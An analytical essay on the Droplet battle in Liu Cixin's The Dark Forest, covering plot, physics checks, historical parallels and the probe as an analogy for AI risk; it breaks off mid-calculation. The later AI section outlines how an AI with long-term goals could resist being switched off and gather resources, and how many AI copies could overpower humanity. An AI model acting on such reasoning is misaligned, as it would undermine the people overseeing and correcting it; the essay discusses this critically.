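# The Droplet in Liu Cixin's The Dark Forest and its use in arguments about AI

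## What happens when the probe meets the fleet

The Droplet is an alien space probe in *The Dark Forest*, a science fiction novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, published in 2008 and in Joel Martinsen's English translation in 2015. The novel is the second in a trilogy, between *The Three-Body Problem* and *Death's End*. Late in the novel the probe, which is three and a half metres long and carries no conventional weapon, destroys about two thousand human warships in half an hour. Readers have taken the episode as a parable about overconfidence, and some writers have applied it to artificial intelligence. How well it applies depends on details of the plot, several of which differ between summaries of the novel.

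### Four centuries' notice

Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist, reveals Earth's position by answering a signal from a planet four light-years away. The planet's inhabitants, the Trisolarans, want a stable home because the irregular motion of their three suns keeps wrecking their civilization. They launch an invasion fleet that will take about four hundred years to reach Earth.

According to the LitCharts study guide to *The Three-Body Problem*, the Trisolaran leader worries that humans, though far behind, are advancing so fast that they could be well ahead by the time the fleet arrives. In response, Trisolaran engineers build sophons. They unfold a single proton into a flat sheet, cover it with circuitry and fold it up again to make a computer the size of a particle. Sophons travel at close to the speed of light to Earth, where they spy on everything and report home instantly. They also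 scramble the results of particle accelerator experiments, so humans can keep using the physics they already know but cannot discover more.

Sophons cannot read thoughts, so the United Nations appoints four strategists, called Wallfacers, to make plans in their heads and tell nobody. One of them, a sociologist named Luo Ji, has little interest in the job. He goes into hibernation and wakes about two centuries into the crisis.

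The world he wakes to has already been through one collapse. Defence spending ruined the economy and the land, and the population fell from 8.3 billion to 3.5 billion in half a century, according to SuperSummary's *The Dark Forest*, a study guide to the novel. People then gave up on the war and tried to live decently, and technology advanced quickly again. By year 205 of the crisis, most people live in comfortable underground cities, and three independent space fleets (Asian, European and American) patrol the Solar System. Their ships can reach about 15% of the speed of light, against about 10% for the Trisolarans, and far outnumber the roughly 300 enemy ships people expect to arrive. Because humanity is ahead on every measure people can check, the public now debates how generous to be in victory, according to Rehydrate's *Droplet*, the notes to a podcast episode on this part of the book.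 The favoured plan, called the "Strong Survival Plan", would let the Trisolarans settle on Mars.

One officer, Zhang Beihai, doubts all of this. He has spent his career pretending to believe in victory, and he now hijacks the warship *Natural Selection* and flees into deep space, with four ships in pursuit. He argues from military history that Genghis Khan's cavalry moved as fast as twentieth-century armoured units and a Song dynasty crossbow shot about as far as a modern assault rifle, yet neither would stand a chance against a modern army. "Fundamental theory determines everything," he says in a passage quoted by SuperSummary, and the sophons have stopped humanity from advancing its fundamental theory.

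### The interception

The Droplet is the first of several probes that the Trisolarans have sent ahead of their fleet. Astronomers lose sight of it when its engine shuts down. They find it again after a hydrogen bomb scatters oil film from Neptune into a thin cloud at the edge of the Solar System, because anything that flies through the cloud leaves a trail. Astronomers see from another such cloud that one ship of the main fleet is failing to slow down with the rest and will arrive fifty years early. People celebrate because they think the Trisolarans want to negotiate.

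Once telescopes can make it out, the probe looks like a drop of mercury. LitCharts' *The Dark Forest* gives its beauty as part of the reason people think it might be a peace offering. All three fleets want to receive it, and none will let another claim to have got there first. So they go together, over two thousand ships by Rehydrate's count, and line up in a single rectangle. The formation is also meant to impress the Trisolarans, and nobody has chosen it with fighting in mind.

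The commanders do take precautions. An unmanned ship approaches first and seizes the probe with a robot arm, whose steel claw Liu compares to "the hairy hand of Australopithecus clutching a pearl". The main fear is that the probe is a bomb. The forum user Stocking Anarchy, in *Calc Death's End*, quotes a passage from the novel in which gravitational instruments put the probe's mass at "less than ten tons". The passage takes the worst conceivable blast to be five tons of matter annihilating five tons of antimatter, which would release about 200,000 megatons. That is a sound upper limit on an explosion, but the Droplet does not explode. When it sits quietly in the claw, people on Earth conclude that it is harmless, and the UN begins preparing for peace talks.

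Ding Yi, an elderly physicist the fleets have picked to make first contact, is uneasy because the object looks nothing like a probe. Before he leaves the warship *Quantum*, he urges its captain to prepare the crew for an emergency departure.

A day after the capture, Ding Yi examines the Droplet in person with three officers. Any polished metal shows ridges and pits under enough magnification, but this surface stays a perfect mirror at every power their instruments can reach. It has no scratches, although it has crossed four light-years of interstellar dust. He hits it with a rock pick and leaves no mark. He then realizes that it is made of matter bound by the strong interaction, the force that holds atomic nuclei together, on a scale human science had thought impossible. In LitCharts' account, he says that it makes the toughest material on Earth look like paper. He tells the others to run.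 An officer tries to order the fleet to scatter, but communications have gone dead. A light grows at the tip of the Droplet, and its heat destroys the research ship and everyone aboard.

The filmmaker Ren Wang made *Waterdrop*, a 14-minute tribute to this first contact. Lough (2016) recommended it to the publisher's readers in *This is How it Feels to Read Cixin Liu's The Dark Forest*. Liu said of the film, "This is the kind of film I have in mind."

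### Half an hour

The Droplet accelerates towards the nearest corner of the rectangular formation. The fleet at first concludes that the probe has blown itself up, as some had feared it would. The Droplet passes through the first ship with no apparent resistance, hitting the fusion engine, and the ship explodes. The other ships in the row are lined up directly behind, and the Droplet continues through them until it has destroyed all hundred.

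Nobody aboard the other ships knows what is happening. Radar shows nothing, and officers who believe the probe is gone do not look for it. By the time evacuation orders go out, the second and third rows have also been destroyed. Ships trying to break formation run into each other. When crews finally identify the attacker, they fire on it without effect. According to *水滴*, an entry in the Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia, gamma rays do not affect the Droplet, and steel-cored projectiles hitting it at tens of kilometres per second change its speed but leave the shell intact. It can also turn at sharp angles without slowing down, so a ship that has left its row is only slightly safer than one that stayed.

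Retellings disagree about the size of the fleet and how quickly the droplet destroys it. SuperSummary gives two minutes for the first hundred ships, and LitCharts just over one. LitCharts has more than half the fleet destroyed after twenty minutes and all of it within thirty, while TV Tropes, a fan wiki, gives "a matter of hours". Another LitCharts page puts the fleet at "over 1,000 ships". At a minute and a quarter per row of a hundred, two thousand ships would last about twenty-five minutes, which fits the half hour. At two minutes per row, they would last forty. A fleet of barely a thousand, at the faster rate, would last under a quarter of an hour, less than half the reported thirty minutes. The consistent figures are therefore a fleet of just over two thousand, a little more than a minute for the first row, and thirty minutes for the whole fleet.

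The number of survivors causes more confusion. Quinn's video essay *The Tragedy of Starship Earth* has seven ships escaping the Solar System, while other summaries have two. Both numbers are right. Two ships, *Quantum* and *Bronze Age*, escaped the battle. The count of seven also includes *Natural Selection* and its four pursuers (*Blue Space*, *Enterprise*, *Deep Space* and *Ultimate Law*), which were on the far side of the Solar System and never met the Droplet.

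*Quantum* and *Bronze Age* escaped because of Ding Yi. He disliked the look of the probe, and their captains went along with him when he urged them to put their crews into what the novel calls the deep-sea state. In this state, people float in an oxygen-carrying liquid and can survive accelerations that would otherwise crush them. Entering it takes time, and a ship whose crew has not done so can only flee slowly, because accelerating hard would kill everyone on board. The two ships were no tougher or better armed than the rest, but they could leave at once because their crews were ready. Readers disagree about whether the whole fleet could have saved itself this way.

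### What the Droplet is

In the novel, the Droplet needs no warhead because nothing it hits can damage it. In an ordinary collision both bodies deform and break, but the Droplet cannot deform, so the warship it hits takes all the damage and the ship's fusion fuel explodes.

The Droplet's remaining properties follow more or less from its shell. Moegirlpedia puts its temperature very close to absolute zero, since particles locked in place by the strong force cannot vibrate. The locked particles also give the shell its mirror finish. The Droplet returns no radar echo, although a mirror should reflect radio waves well. Moegirlpedia attributes this to the shell shifting whatever strikes it into visible light. A ring of light at the pointed tail, at more than ten million degrees, drives the probe forward and incinerates whatever is close behind. The Droplet cannot see on its own, so the sophons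 presumably steer it.

Many readers come away with the idea that the Droplet must be extraordinarily dense, since the strong force normally operates inside atomic nuclei and nuclei are the densest ordinary matter there is. It is easy to check. Nuclear matter has a density of about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms per cubic metre. The Droplet is 3.5 metres long. Suppose that it is 1.4 metres across at its widest (the width is a guess, but nothing hangs on it) and treat it as half a ball with a cone behind. Its volume is then a little over 2 cubic metres, and a solid Droplet of nuclear matter would have a mass of

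2.15 m³ × 2.3 × 10¹⁷ kg/m³ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ kg.

That mass is nearly fifty times that of Phobos, the larger moon of Mars, and about fifty trillion times the ten-ton upper limit measured by the fleet. A hundred metres from such an object, gravity would be more than three hundred times as strong as on Earth's surface.

Perhaps only the skin is nuclear matter and the inside is hollow or light. The same guess at the shape gives a surface of about 9 square metres. Spread over that area at nuclear density, ten tons would form a layer 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres thick, roughly the width of three protons. The probe's average density, with ten tons in 2 cubic metres, is at most about that of titanium.

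The Droplet therefore cannot be made of nuclear matter, and in the story it isn't. According to Moegirlpedia, a device inside it generates a field that extends the strong force beyond the nucleus to act between atoms, and cancels the electromagnetic forces that would normally act there. The atoms keep the spacing of an ordinary solid, but the bonds between them become enormously stronger. This avoids the problem of mass but requires a field that nobody has any reason to think exists. Atoms in a solid are about 100,000 times farther apart than the distance over which the strong force acts, and no known effect extends its range at all. Liu's invented technology suits the plot because human engineers could not have developed it by improving their own alloys. They would have needed new fundamental physics.

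### Afterwards

Society on Earth breaks down at the news. Crowds destroy the spaceports and space elevators with lasers so that nobody else can get away. Of the seven ships that escaped, only two survive. In each group, the crews work out that they don't have enough fuel and supplies for everyone to reach another star, and that the other crews must be thinking the same. *Ultimate Law* fires first, with bombs that kill by infrasound and leave the hull intact. *Blue Space* survives because its crew had pumped out the air that would have carried the sound. On the other side of the Solar System, *Bronze Age* kills the crew of *Quantum* in the same way.

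The Droplet goes on to Earth. Luo Ji, wrongly sure that it is coming for him, drives out onto an empty plain so that nobody else will die. Its target is the Sun, which in the trilogy can amplify a radio message and send it across interstellar distances, as it did with Ye Wenjie's reply to Trisolaris. The Droplet beams radio waves at the Sun without pause, on every frequency that the Sun can amplify and too strongly for any human signal to get through, so Earth can no longer broadcast to the stars.

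Luo Ji's theory, which gives the novel its title, explains the purpose of the jamming. He argues that civilizations cannot verify each other's intentions across light-years, so the safest thing for each to do is destroy any other it detects. Before his hibernation, he tested the idea by broadcasting the position of a star some fifty light-years away, and someone has since destroyed that star. Humanity could therefore have Trisolaris destroyed by broadcasting its position, but the jamming prevents this.

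Luo Ji secretly regains the ability to broadcast the location of Trisolaris. The government puts him to work on a plan to spread more dust clouds with hydrogen bombs, and he spends years working out exactly where each bomb should go. Then he digs his own grave, points a pistol at his heart and addresses the sophons. If his heart stops, the bombs will explode, and their positions will reveal the locations of both Trisolaris and Earth to anyone watching. He gives the Trisolarans thirty seconds to answer. According to SuperSummary, they had seen him positioning the bombs but assumed he was burying himself in work. They accept his terms, even though humanity still has no way to damage a Droplet. The Droplet stops jamming the Sun, and the other probes and the invasion fleet turn aside.

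*Death's End* (Liu, 2016) takes up the story half a century after the battle, with deterrence holding and Earth growing rich from Trisolaran knowledge. Deterrence fails the first time the switch changes hands, when Luo Ji passes it to Cheng Xin. Six Droplets head for Earth and its surroundings at 25,000 kilometres per second, leaving Cheng ten minutes to decide whether to use the switch. The Trisolarans have correctly bet that she will not, because using it would doom both worlds.

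A Droplet suffers only one defeat in the trilogy, far from Earth. Trisolaran forces also attack *Gravity*, a ship with its own transmitter that had set out to arrest the crew of *Blue Space*. By then, the *Blue Space* crew have found a region where space has a fourth dimension. A person in four-dimensional space can reach into a sealed three-dimensional object without going through its shell, just as we can touch the inside of a circle drawn on paper without crossing the line. The crew reach into the Droplet this way and disable it.

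## Why the fleet lost: a mistake, or a gap that nothing could close

People draw two lessons from the battle, often together. One is that the commanders judged badly and a more careful fleet would have done better. The other is that the Trisolarans were so far ahead that nothing the commanders decided could have mattered much. These are hard to reconcile, because it is odd to blame the admirals for losing to the Droplet if nobody could have beaten it. But the fleet lost nearly every ship, and the details of the novel suggest that better judgment could have saved many of them without winning the battle.

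### The case for a blunder

*The Darkness of The Dark Forest* (2025), a hostile review by the blogger Very Public Sociologist, complains that the fleet's formation shows the people of the future have forgotten everything navies ever learned at sea. The complaint is fair. Twentieth-century navies spread their ships out so that one nuclear weapon could not sink a whole task force. The fleet's commanders packed their ships together even though a bomb was exactly what they feared.

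Some readers find this so stupid that they stop believing in the characters. The three fleets give more thought to who gets the place of honour than to what the probe might do. Humanity makes other bad decisions too, so its defeats hardly require an alien superweapon to explain them. It wrecks its economy by arming for a war four centuries away. It makes fleeing the Solar System a crime because not everyone could go. Later it hands the deterrent to a candidate who will not use it, and arrests Luo Ji, whose threat had kept the peace.

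The fleet ignored a sensible rule, which is to treat an enemy's unexplained action as dangerous until you find the reason for it. The probe crossed four light-years, stopped, and let a robot arm pick it up. Nobody knew why, and most people settled on the explanation they liked best. The Trisolarans broke the same rule when they watched Luo Ji place his bombs and left him alone, and they had to give up their invasion because of that mistake. So judgment still matters when one side has a huge technological lead, at least for that side.

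### Tumu, Changping and Midway

Defenders of the novel answer that real commanders have been just as foolish, and they cite three battles as proof. Each battle needs checking, because a defeat caused by bad decisions supports a different lesson from one caused by the enemy's better weapons.

In the summer of 1449 the Zhengtong Emperor of Ming China, aged twenty-one, led an enormous army against the Oirat Mongols at the urging of Wang Zhen, the eunuch who dominated his court. The army achieved nothing and turned back. On the way home it camped at Tumu, a post station with no water, because Wang Zhen would not leave his baggage train behind and press on to a walled town nearby. The Mongols surrounded the camp, destroyed the army and captured the emperor. The novel's defenders speak of 200,000 dead within two weeks, but the campaign lasted about four weeks, and modern historians distrust the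 traditional numbers. It is still clear enough that bad command caused the defeat, since the Ming had far more men and had guns.

Zhao Kuo's defeat at Changping in 260 BC is an even clearer case of a loss caused by mistakes, because the two armies fought with much the same weapons. The state of Zhao had been holding off its rival Qin from behind fortifications. Its king lost patience, believed a rumour that Qin's agents had planted, and gave the command to Zhao Kuo, who knew war mainly from books and whose mother begged the king not to appoint him. Zhao Kuo attacked. The Qin general Bai Qi drew him forward, cut his supply line and starved his army for forty-six days. The historian Sima Qian puts Zhao's losses at 450,000, well above the 200,000 to 300,000 that the novel's defenders give, and nobody can verify either number.

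Midway, in June 1942, is a more mixed case. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku planned to lure out the American carriers and sink them, but American codebreakers had worked out where and roughly when he would strike. Japan lost four carriers and the United States one. The Japanese were overconfident. In war games before the operation, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers, and Yamamoto's chief of staff reduced the number of hits and refloated one of the carriers. Yamamoto also spread his forces so widely that his battleships were too far away to help. Neither side had clearly better equipment, since the Japanese had better torpedoes and a more agile fighter, and the Americans had radar. Of the three battles, Midway comes closest to the Droplet, because the losers could not see the advantage that beat them. But Japan could have removed that advantage by changing its codes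 in time.

These battles answer the charge that nobody could be so foolish, but none of them involves an army whose weapons could not hurt the enemy. A closer match is the battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, in 1898, where an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern rifles and artillery killed more than ten thousand Mahdist soldiers in a morning and lost about fifty of its own. Judgment mattered even there, because the Mahdist leader attacked across open ground in daylight after some of his commanders had urged him to attack at night, when his men might have got close enough to fight. A night attack could have killed far more Anglo-Egyptian soldiers, but it probably would not have kept the British out of Sudan for long.

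### The case for an unclosable gap

Jason Crawford draws the second lesson from the trilogy, though he hates it. In *The theme of the Three-Body Problem trilogy*, on The Roots of Progress, he describes a humanity that thinks, plans and builds, but fails anyway because it faces forces beyond its comprehension. He compares people in the trilogy to toddlers fighting a team of Navy SEALs and blames most of their failures on "unavoidable ignorance".

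Crawford's best example comes after the Droplet. Humanity sees an unknown civilization destroy Trisolaris by punching a hole through one of its stars, and builds cities that can shelter behind Jupiter from the same kind of attack. The attack on the Solar System then uses a different weapon, so learning from experience doesn't help. Crawford concedes only two unforced errors in the trilogy, and the fleet's formation is not one of them. The two are choosing Cheng Xin over her ruthless rival Wade to hold the deterrent, and banning research into light-speed travel.

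The novel supports him on the fighting itself, because better gunnery would change nothing once the Droplet starts moving. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, Liu compares human weapons hitting the Droplet to waves striking a reef, and concludes that "nothing in the solar system could destroy it." *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, published in *Made in China Journal*, gives a similar reading, in which Earth "does not stand a chance".

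People may still have had some way of knowing they might be in danger. A line from *Death's End* that is popular on Goodreads reads, "Weakness and ignorance are not barriers to survival, but arrogance is." That is hard to reconcile with a message of pure helplessness, though a single line does not settle what a trilogy means. A Very Public Sociologist finds and dislikes both messages in the book, saying that Liu shows people as credulous and cruel and also treats them as children who know nothing. This seems accurate as a description, since the crowd in *The Dark Forest* is foolish and also faces something that wisdom could not have beaten.

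### What people knew before contact

Whether the ignorance was unavoidable depends on what people could have worked out before the fleet set off.

Everyone knew that the sophons had blocked particle physics for two centuries, and that the new warships were therefore better engineering on top of old theory. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, calls the block "technological strangulation" and considers whether a real country could copy it. One obstacle she sees is that you can't suppress dangerous knowledge unless you know which knowledge is dangerous, and that presumes you already understand it. By the same reasoning, the Trisolarans probably already had the physics they were blocking, and they thought it mattered enough to block.

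The Trisolarans sabotaged human science because they feared what humanity could do with four centuries of free research. The sabotage can be read more hopefully, as evidence that they could not have been very far ahead, since nobody sabotages a rival who poses no threat. But humanity had lost two of those centuries by the time of the battle, so the Trisolarans' fear doesn't show that the gap was small by then.

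The sophons were even stronger evidence. The Trisolarans had unfolded a proton and built a computer on it, so they could engineer matter on a scale where humans could not. This did not suggest a ramming probe in particular, and a reasonable person might have thought that the technique worked only on single particles. But after the sophons, nobody had good grounds for assuming that a Trisolaran object was as simple as it looked.

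The speed comparison measured engines, not armour or weapons. It was good evidence that human ships could outrun the invasion fleet, which would have been a reason to plan an escape if escape had been legal. The number of ships was no more informative, since outnumbering an enemy helps only if your ships can damage theirs. People thought they had narrowed the gap as a whole because they had narrowed the parts they could measure.

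LitCharts points to a smaller clue. The crew sent to track the probe saw it directly ahead when their calculations put it 14,000 kilometres away. The study guide suggests that the probe could move faster than people expected. The discrepancy might equally have been a tracking error, but either way the crew had learned not to trust their understanding of how the probe moved.

The day the Droplet spent in the robot's claw without incident was the weakest evidence that it was safe, but it had the most influence. It counted only against a bomb triggered by touch, and people took it as evidence against every danger. They also wasted the day. The two tests that exposed the Droplet needed a magnifier and a rock pick, and a robot could have carried both while the fleet stayed well back. So calling the loss "unavoidable" seems wrong. Nobody could have known how to make strong-interaction material,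 but one old man found out in a few minutes that the probe was made of something impossible.

LitCharts lists four characters who were right to be sceptical (Luo Ji, Zhang Beihai, Ding Yi and the policeman Shi Qiang) and suggests that the evidence did not justify the general optimism. Four sceptics in a novel prove little, because the novelist decides who is right. It matters more that their doubts did not depend on secret information about the probe. Zhang's father belonged to the Future Historians, who had predicted both the economic collapse and the final defeat about two centuries earlier.

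Scepticism did not have to mean giving up, either. LitCharts' *Trisolaran Probe Symbol Analysis* treats despair as no better than hope, because both lead characters to stop doing the strategic work that might help. Before contact, the evidence showed only that the probe might be unbeatable, but that was enough reason to act.

### Twenty ships or two thousand

A made-up example shows how little suspicion the commanders needed. Suppose that there are 2,000 ships and a 1% chance that the probe is hostile and unbeatable. Otherwise it is harmless. If all the ships gather around it and it attacks, they all die, so the expected loss is

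0.01 × 2,000 = 20 ships.

If 20 ships inspect the probe and the other 1,980 disperse to where it cannot reach them, the expected loss falls to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 ships, a hundredth of what it was. It falls by the same factor whatever the probability of danger, but at one in ten thousand the saving would be only about a fifth of a ship.

The commanders had to weigh this against what they would lose by staying away, which was mostly pride. Sending twenty-one ships, seven from each fleet, would have settled the rivalry between the fleets. The display of strength was worth very little, because the sophons had watched humanity build every ship.

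If the probe can hunt down dispersed ships and catches a share *f* of them, the expected loss becomes 0.01 × (20 + 1,980*f*).

| Share of dispersed ships caught | Ships lost if the probe attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.2 |
| Half | 1,010 | 10.1 |
| All | 2,000 | 20 |

If the probe catches every ship, dispersing achieves nothing and only the second lesson holds. If it catches half, dispersing is still worthwhile as long as the maneuver itself loses fewer than about ten ships.

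We can make a rough guess at *f* from the novels. In *Death's End* the Droplets travel at 25,000 kilometres per second, about 8% of the speed of light. Suppose that this is their top speed, and that the human ships start a million kilometres apart with full fuel tanks and their crews already in the deep-sea state, able to accelerate at a hundred times Earth's gravity. (These are all assumptions, and full tanks are a generous one, since *Natural Selection* burned most of its remaining fuel to reach 1% of the speed of light.) The Droplet then needs 40 seconds to get from one ship to the next, and after about seven hours the fleeing ships are moving faster than it is. By then it could have hit at most about 640 of them, and in practice fewer, because the gaps keep widening. That makes *f* no more than about a third, and the expected loss less than 7 ships.

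But if a Droplet can exceed 15% of the speed of light, no human ship can outrun it, and it could eventually catch them all. The commanders had no way of knowing whether it could, but either way, dispersing could hardly have left them worse off than lining up.

The survivors could not have protected Earth, because none of their weapons would have worked on the Droplet. But they could have escaped, as *Quantum* and *Bronze Age* did. Even in the rectangular formation, more ships might have escaped if more crews had entered the deep-sea state beforehand.

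## How the Droplet has been applied to AI, and where the comparison fails

Very few people seem to have applied the Droplet to AI. Web and news searches in English and Chinese found one clear case, though there may be others in podcasts. Two papers use other parts of the trilogy. *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent Minds in the LLM Era* (Ou, 2026) uses the Wallfacers and the Trisolarans' inability to hide their thoughts to discuss language models. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an economics discussion paper, uses the dark forest idea to argue that any advanced aliens we meet would probably be dangerous machines. Neither paper is about a probe that only looks harmless, so neither counts as a use of the Droplet.

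### An investment firm's reading

The one clear case of the Droplet being applied to AI is *刘慈欣谈AI* ("Liu Cixin on AI"), an article that the venture capital firm 纪源资本 published on the news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) in December 2026. Most of the article concerns Liu's opinions about AI, and the Droplet gets two short paragraphs. The firm uses the battle to illustrate how cruel a technological generation gap (技术代差) can be, meaning a lead so large that the weaker side's weapons no longer matter.

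The firm says the Droplet is not an AI, but it draws two looser connections between them. A drone that combined very strong materials with its own navigation and target recognition might come to resemble the Droplet, and people would need breakthroughs in AI before they could make such a material. The point about materials is more interesting because it compares AI to the Trisolaran engineers rather than to the Droplet. Whoever had the best AI for research would then be the one sending probes.

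None of this is an argument that AI will produce such a gap, and the comparison is the firm's own. Liu's name is in the headline, but the article reports nothing he said about the Droplet and AI. As a venture capital firm, the firm also has a financial interest in the idea that one breakthrough can change everything.

### What Liu says about AI

Liu's own remarks about AI are more hopeful than the battle might suggest. In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), an interview from October, he says he has "a strong affection for AI". He argues that humans evolved to survive in the wilderness and will never spread into the universe with their current bodies and minds, but that AI might do it for them. He thinks that future would be meaningful even if it did not belong to humans. He also thinks the usual idea of the singularity, in which AI rapidly overtakes people and upends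 every institution, may be too simple, because people still have options and may merge with the machines.

He was gloomier in March, at a panel discussion whose transcript Mi, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The pull of reality and the edge of imagination"). There he called handing work and decisions over to AI a road of no return. He said AI might give the power back if people asked, but by then they might not want it or know how to use it. He also took up a comparison of AI to an express train that passes us in an instant without stopping and then quickly gets further away. He therefore doubted that merging with AI would achieve much, since the human part would add so little. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in October. He may have changed his mind, or his view may vary from day to day.

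A further remark from October suggests that his optimism is conditional. *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (Chen, 2026) reports that he called AI a philosophical "other", like aliens. If AI passes the singularity while humans stay as they are, AI becomes the alien, and survival becomes the first question.

Liu comes closest to the Droplet's lesson about a hidden gap when he talks about ants. In remarks reported by 凤凰网, he says an ant on a table cannot tell how intelligent a person is because the difference is too large for it to grasp, and people would be no better at judging a mind far above their own. But the danger he described in March involves no first encounter. People give up one task after another without any conflict, usually because the machine does it better. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, told the same panel that this was already happening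 to him with programming. His AI agents write more code than he can read, and he expects people to eventually leave the checking to AI as well. The advice to keep the fleet well back is not much use to people who already depend on AI.

### The argument in four steps

The 凤凰网 article offers a picture, so the argument behind it needs spelling out. It goes roughly like this:

1. The comparisons people can see, such as ship speeds or test scores, can mislead them about who would win.
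2. The advantage that decides the outcome can stay hidden until someone uses it.
3. One small agent with such an advantage can beat a massed force.
4. So nobody should stake everything on the first encounter.

The premises are easy to accept because they are only about what *can* happen, but the conclusion also requires a chance of disaster worth worrying about and a precaution that does less harm than it prevents. For the fleet, a 1% chance was enough, because keeping most of the ships away would have sacrificed little except pride. Precautions with AI usually have greater downsides. A hospital that waits a year for a better diagnostic system will lose patients whom the system would have saved. The size of the risk therefore matters more than it did for the fleet, and we can't estimate it from the novel.

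"Staking everything" also needs a meaning for AI. A reasonable one is giving a single new model control of many vital systems before anyone has watched it work somewhere that failure is cheap. Suppose that 100 hospitals all rely on one model, and that there is a 1% chance it has a hidden flaw that will shut down every hospital using it. The expected loss is one hospital, but it comes as a 1% chance of losing all hundred at once. Now suppose that they use ten different models, ten hospitals to each, with the same 1% chance of a flaw in each model. The expected loss is still one hospital. The chance of losing all of them, if the flaws are independent, drops to

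0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

So variety would reduce the chance of a total loss here, but not the average damage. That reduction depends heavily on the models having independent flaws. Models that learn from similar data by similar methods probably share some flaws, so ten of them may behave more like two or three independent ones.

### Where AI differs from the probe

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that people build AI themselves, and they can test it thousands of times, look inside it, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the new one. The Droplet arrived finished, and the fleet had only one object and one day to study it. I don't think any reply removes this weakness, but two reduce it. First, developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves, so they can have every number in it and still not know why it does what it does. Second, a test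 rules out only the danger it looks for. The Droplet spent a day in the robot's claw and nothing happened, but that ruled out only a bomb that goes off when touched.

Liu's ant could be a third reply, but the comparison is too broad, because people can measure an ability far above their own whenever they can check the result. A poor chess player may have no idea why a computer's move is good, but he learns that the computer is better when he loses. The ant is a better comparison for work that nobody can check until much later, such as a twenty-year economic plan.

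Testing also mainly helps the people who get to do it. A company may study its new model for months before release, while everyone else first encounters it as a finished product and from the outside, much as the fleet encountered the probe. How much they know at that point depends on what the company tells them.

The comparison also fails on hostility. The Trisolarans had launched an invasion, so the fleet had good reason to suspect their probe. AI is not a declared enemy, so anyone who expects an AI to act against people has to explain why it would. The usual explanation is that a system with almost any long-term goal, even one with no hatred of people, will do better at it if nobody switches it off and if it has more money and computers, which gives it a reason to resist control. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems develop such goals, and the novel provides no evidence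 about it.

One could also reply that the Droplet is only a tool and that the Trisolarans who steer it are the enemy. On that reading, the parable fits a government or criminal group using AI against other people, without assuming anything about what the AI wants. The dark forest theory fits AI less well, because AI developers are not light-years away from their systems. The investment firm raises the possibility that AI systems could arm against each other out of mutual suspicion, but it concedes that an AI may have nothing like a living thing's survival instinct.

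Humanity had never seen a Droplet before, whereas each AI model follows weaker ones, whose failures are usually small enough to learn from. This warning should make a complete surprise much less likely, but steady progress does not always produce steady effects. Suppose an AI must get all 100 steps of a job right, cannot correct its mistakes, and makes each mistake independently of the others.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of finishing the job |
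|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An improvement of five percentage points in the left-hand column takes the system from useless to reliable at the whole job. Real systems can correct some of their errors, which makes the change less abrupt, but the example shows how people could watch every step and still be surprised by the result.

Liu has a different reason to expect a jump. According to 凤凰网, he had expected other kinds of AI research to break through before systems trained on huge amounts of data did. He mentions symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules, and evolutionary methods, which generate many candidate programs and keep the best. If one of these now made a major advance and was combined with existing models, he thinks the result could be far more intelligent than anyone expected. He also worries about AI that helps design its successor. He thinks this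 is limited because machines can use only as much computing power as people provide, but the limit works only if people choose to restrict that power.

Besides, the sophons had given the fleet a warning, and it did little good.

### Fiction and history

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for decades that superintelligence could destroy humanity, but his objection to using fiction as evidence applies to the parable too. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he criticized people for treating films like *The Terminator* as information about the future. Storytellers choose events because they make a good story, so those events are a terrible sample of what tends to happen. Readers who know a story is invented may still start from it, and argue about whether the future will look like it when they should be asking what else could happen.

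The objection applies fully to the Droplet. Liu chose how strong to make the probe and had the fleet line up in front of it. He told People's Daily that the darker themes of the trilogy began as devices to engage readers, who then took them for a theory of how civilizations behave. He said he might hesitate to include them now, and sometimes feels he has "lit a fire that now burns beyond my control." The Droplet also doesn't prove that a gap so large is possible, since Liu invented the physics behind it. The story can still suggest a question, such as which of our measurements would look exactly the same if we were about to lose.

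James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* deals with the problem by matching each of thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical precedents. Miller argues that these worries extend patterns we already know. The historical events are better evidence than a novel because no author arranged them to make a point.

The capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, Peru, in November 1532 is one of the closest historical parallels to the Droplet's attack. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men, while Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby. One of Atahualpa's envoys had already inspected the Spaniards and thought little of them. Atahualpa left his army outside the town and came to meet them in the square with several thousand attendants, in a procession meant to impress. The Spaniards attacked from the surrounding buildings with horses, steel and guns. Within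 a couple of hours they had killed thousands of people and captured the emperor, with almost no losses of their own.

Unlike the Droplet, the Spaniards could be killed, and the Incas who survived learned how. During the rising of 1536, their commanders trapped several Spanish columns in mountain gorges and rolled boulders onto them. The Spaniards eventually won, with help from local allies, reinforcements and European diseases, but the last independent Inca state held out until 1572. Cajamarca supports the advice about first encounters better than the novel does, because the people who were not in the square had a chance to use what they learned.

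However, anyone can pick historical cases to suit a conclusion. Eleven years before Cajamarca, Ferdinand Magellan led about fifty armoured men ashore on Mactan, in the Philippines, against more than a thousand defenders. He was so confident in his weapons that he told his local allies to stay in their boats and watch, but the defenders killed him. A fair count of small forces with better weapons would have to include the ones that lost, which people remember less well.

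### How big the gap has to be

The Droplet suggests that the thing to fear is an enormous difference in ability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagrees. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) he argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still win, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Round numbers show where a figure like that comes from. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, then, with about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the number of copies is

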